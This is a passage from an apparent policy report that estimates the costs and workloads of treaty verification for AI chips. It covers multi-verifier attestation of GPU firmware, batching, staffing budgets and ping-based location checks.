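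This works only if the chip has to answer before the host can restore the clean firmware. Restarting a large server usually takes minutes and an honest answer takes about two seconds, so a 30-second deadline would allow for a slow network. A restart counter in the signed report would also help, and some other security chips already include one.

Batching also saves work. A server with eight GPUs can send all eight reports in one bundle, and the verifier can return one signed verdict. A rack of 72 GPUs could do the same. Batching reduces the number of messages and verdict signatures, but the verifier still has to check every chip's signature, which is the main calculation. The window stays the same as long as every chip signs a fresh nonce. If the eight-GPU server instead rotated through its chips, one per hour, each chip would go eight hours between reports.

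The verdict on a bundle should list each chip separately. If a verifier gave each rack a single pass or fail, it would refuse 77% of good racks, assuming independent mistakes and the hypothetical 2% rate of wrong refusals used earlier.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Fleets of this size already report to one company. NVIDIA says that its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If 100,000 chips attest every hour to five verifiers, the total is

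100,000 × 24 × 5 = 12 million appraisals a day

Each verifier handles 100,000 an hour, or about 28 a second.

One server could probably handle 28 appraisals a second. On the pessimistic assumption that each appraisal keeps one processor core busy for the full 1.16 seconds measured on the H200, the verifier would need about 32 cores, and a large modern server has over 100. This estimate assumes that reports arrive evenly. If every chip attested in the first minute of the hour, the load would jump to about 1,700 appraisals a second.

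Storage is manageable too. If a report and its certificates take 10 kilobytes, each verifier receives 24 gigabytes a day, or just under 9 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive. The states need to keep these reports for audits, and for recounts after they expel a captured verifier.

Each verifier would receive about 3.5 bundles a second with bundles of eight, or one bundle about every 2.6 seconds with racks of 72.

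### What Let's Encrypt measured

The best operating data on checks run from several places comes from Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority whose 2-of-3 rule was mentioned earlier. In 2020 it handled about 20 certificates a second, close to the 28 appraisals a second in the example.

A study of Let's Encrypt's deployment of multi-location checks examined delays from June to August 2020. The remote locations ran their checks at the same time as the primary one, so they added only the round trip between the two, and the total delay was about the same as for the primary location alone. The remote locations were slightly faster because they used Amazon's cloud, which had better network connections than Let's Encrypt's own data centres.

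Each remote location used about half a megabit per second of bandwidth and cost roughly $100 a month, not counting the engineers who looked after it. The change took about 200 lines of code in the core program. In its first year the system issued more than half a billion certificates.

At that price, five locations would cost $6,000 a year. States can't expect to pay so little, because Let's Encrypt saved money in ways that rival states would have to give up. It used one cloud company for all its remote locations, which avoided separate billing and separate tools for its engineers. Its design also avoided a separate security audit for each location. The price is good evidence that the computing is cheap, but it excludes most of what an independent verifier would spend.

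The study found that when several checks arrived at once, some websites' defences blocked them because they resembled a small attack. Some cheap web hosts couldn't answer that many requests together. Duplicate appraisal avoids this problem because the chip signs one report for all the verifiers, so it has to answer only once.

### Staff, keys and audits

Nobody has published a budget for a state-run verifier, so the figures below are rough estimates. They assume that an engineer costs $150,000 a year, including overheads.

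| Item | Estimated cost per verifier per year |
|---|---|
| Servers, network and storage at two sites | $100,000 |
| Secure key storage at two sites | $150,000 |
| Two people on duty at all times | $1,500,000 |
| Reference-value upkeep, three engineers | $450,000 |
| Dispute handling, three engineers | $450,000 |
| Outside audits | $300,000 |
| Total | about $3 million |

Staff account for four-fifths of this cost. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, so keeping two people on duty at all times takes about ten employees. A longer validity period would reduce that number, but faster computers wouldn't. If verdicts lasted a day, a verifier could close at night and keep an engineer on call, which might save $1 million a year. With hourly verdicts, a small country could still close its verifier at night under a 3-of-5 rule, as long as at least three others stayed open,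 but a unanimity rule would require all five to keep night shifts.

The secure processor that holds the signing key would be a small part of the $150,000 for key storage. Most of the money would pay for a guarded room, a spare at another site, and ceremonies in which several officials watch each key change.

Verifiers have to update their reference values with every firmware and driver release. Copying the manufacturer's signed file takes minutes, but if a tenth of the fleet installs a new version and one verifier loads the values a day late, that verifier will wrongly refuse 240,000 reports. Three engineers could keep up with the files and test them, but studying the firmware for hidden flaws would take a much larger team.

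Disputes are the hardest item to estimate. At the invented 2% error rate, at least one of the five verifiers would refuse a good chip about 230,000 times a day. At a rate 200 times lower, this would still happen about 1,200 times a day. Software would have to sort the refusals into cases and run the replays, leaving the engineers with perhaps a few new cases a week. If the software sorted them badly, three engineers would be far too few.

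Five verifiers would cost about $15 million a year at these rates, and seven about $21 million. That is three or four times the 2015 budget of ABACC, a nuclear inspectorate that sends inspectors to sites in person. For 100,000 chips, five verifiers would cost $150 per chip per year, which is small compared with the tens of thousands of dollars a GPU costs. Because most of the spending is fixed, an agreement covering only 5,000 chips would cost nearly $3,000 per chip per year, and the states might do better to send inspectors more often.

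### The price of checking locations

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so the states in a treaty would probably have to pay for a location check as well. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concluded that the United States could check the locations of exported chips at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It favours a ping-based system, in which trusted servers time how long a chip takes to reply, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

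In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers behind the CSET study, about its cost comparison. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings did. But the simulations covered smugglers, and a treaty has to account for a host state that controls the buildings and the local network. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location. Inspections would be worth more against such a host than they were in the simulations.

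*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the think tank IAPS, gave a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only timing system and maintain it for several years. Even if five states each built one, the total would be less than they would spend on verifiers in a single year. Martin notes that NVIDIA's own tool is free to customers, but a rival state that used it would be relying on NVIDIA for the location too.

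CSET proposes that one third party, certified by the US government, run the servers. Rival states would more likely want to run their own, and here the extra servers would add evidence because each makes its own measurement.

A ping also has to be much quicker than an attestation. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News, which corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. The H200's attestation time varied by about 30 milliseconds from one run to the next, enough to shift the apparent distance by 3,000 km. A location check therefore needs its own very short exchange, separate from the ordinary report and signed with a key that the verifiers can tie to the same chip.
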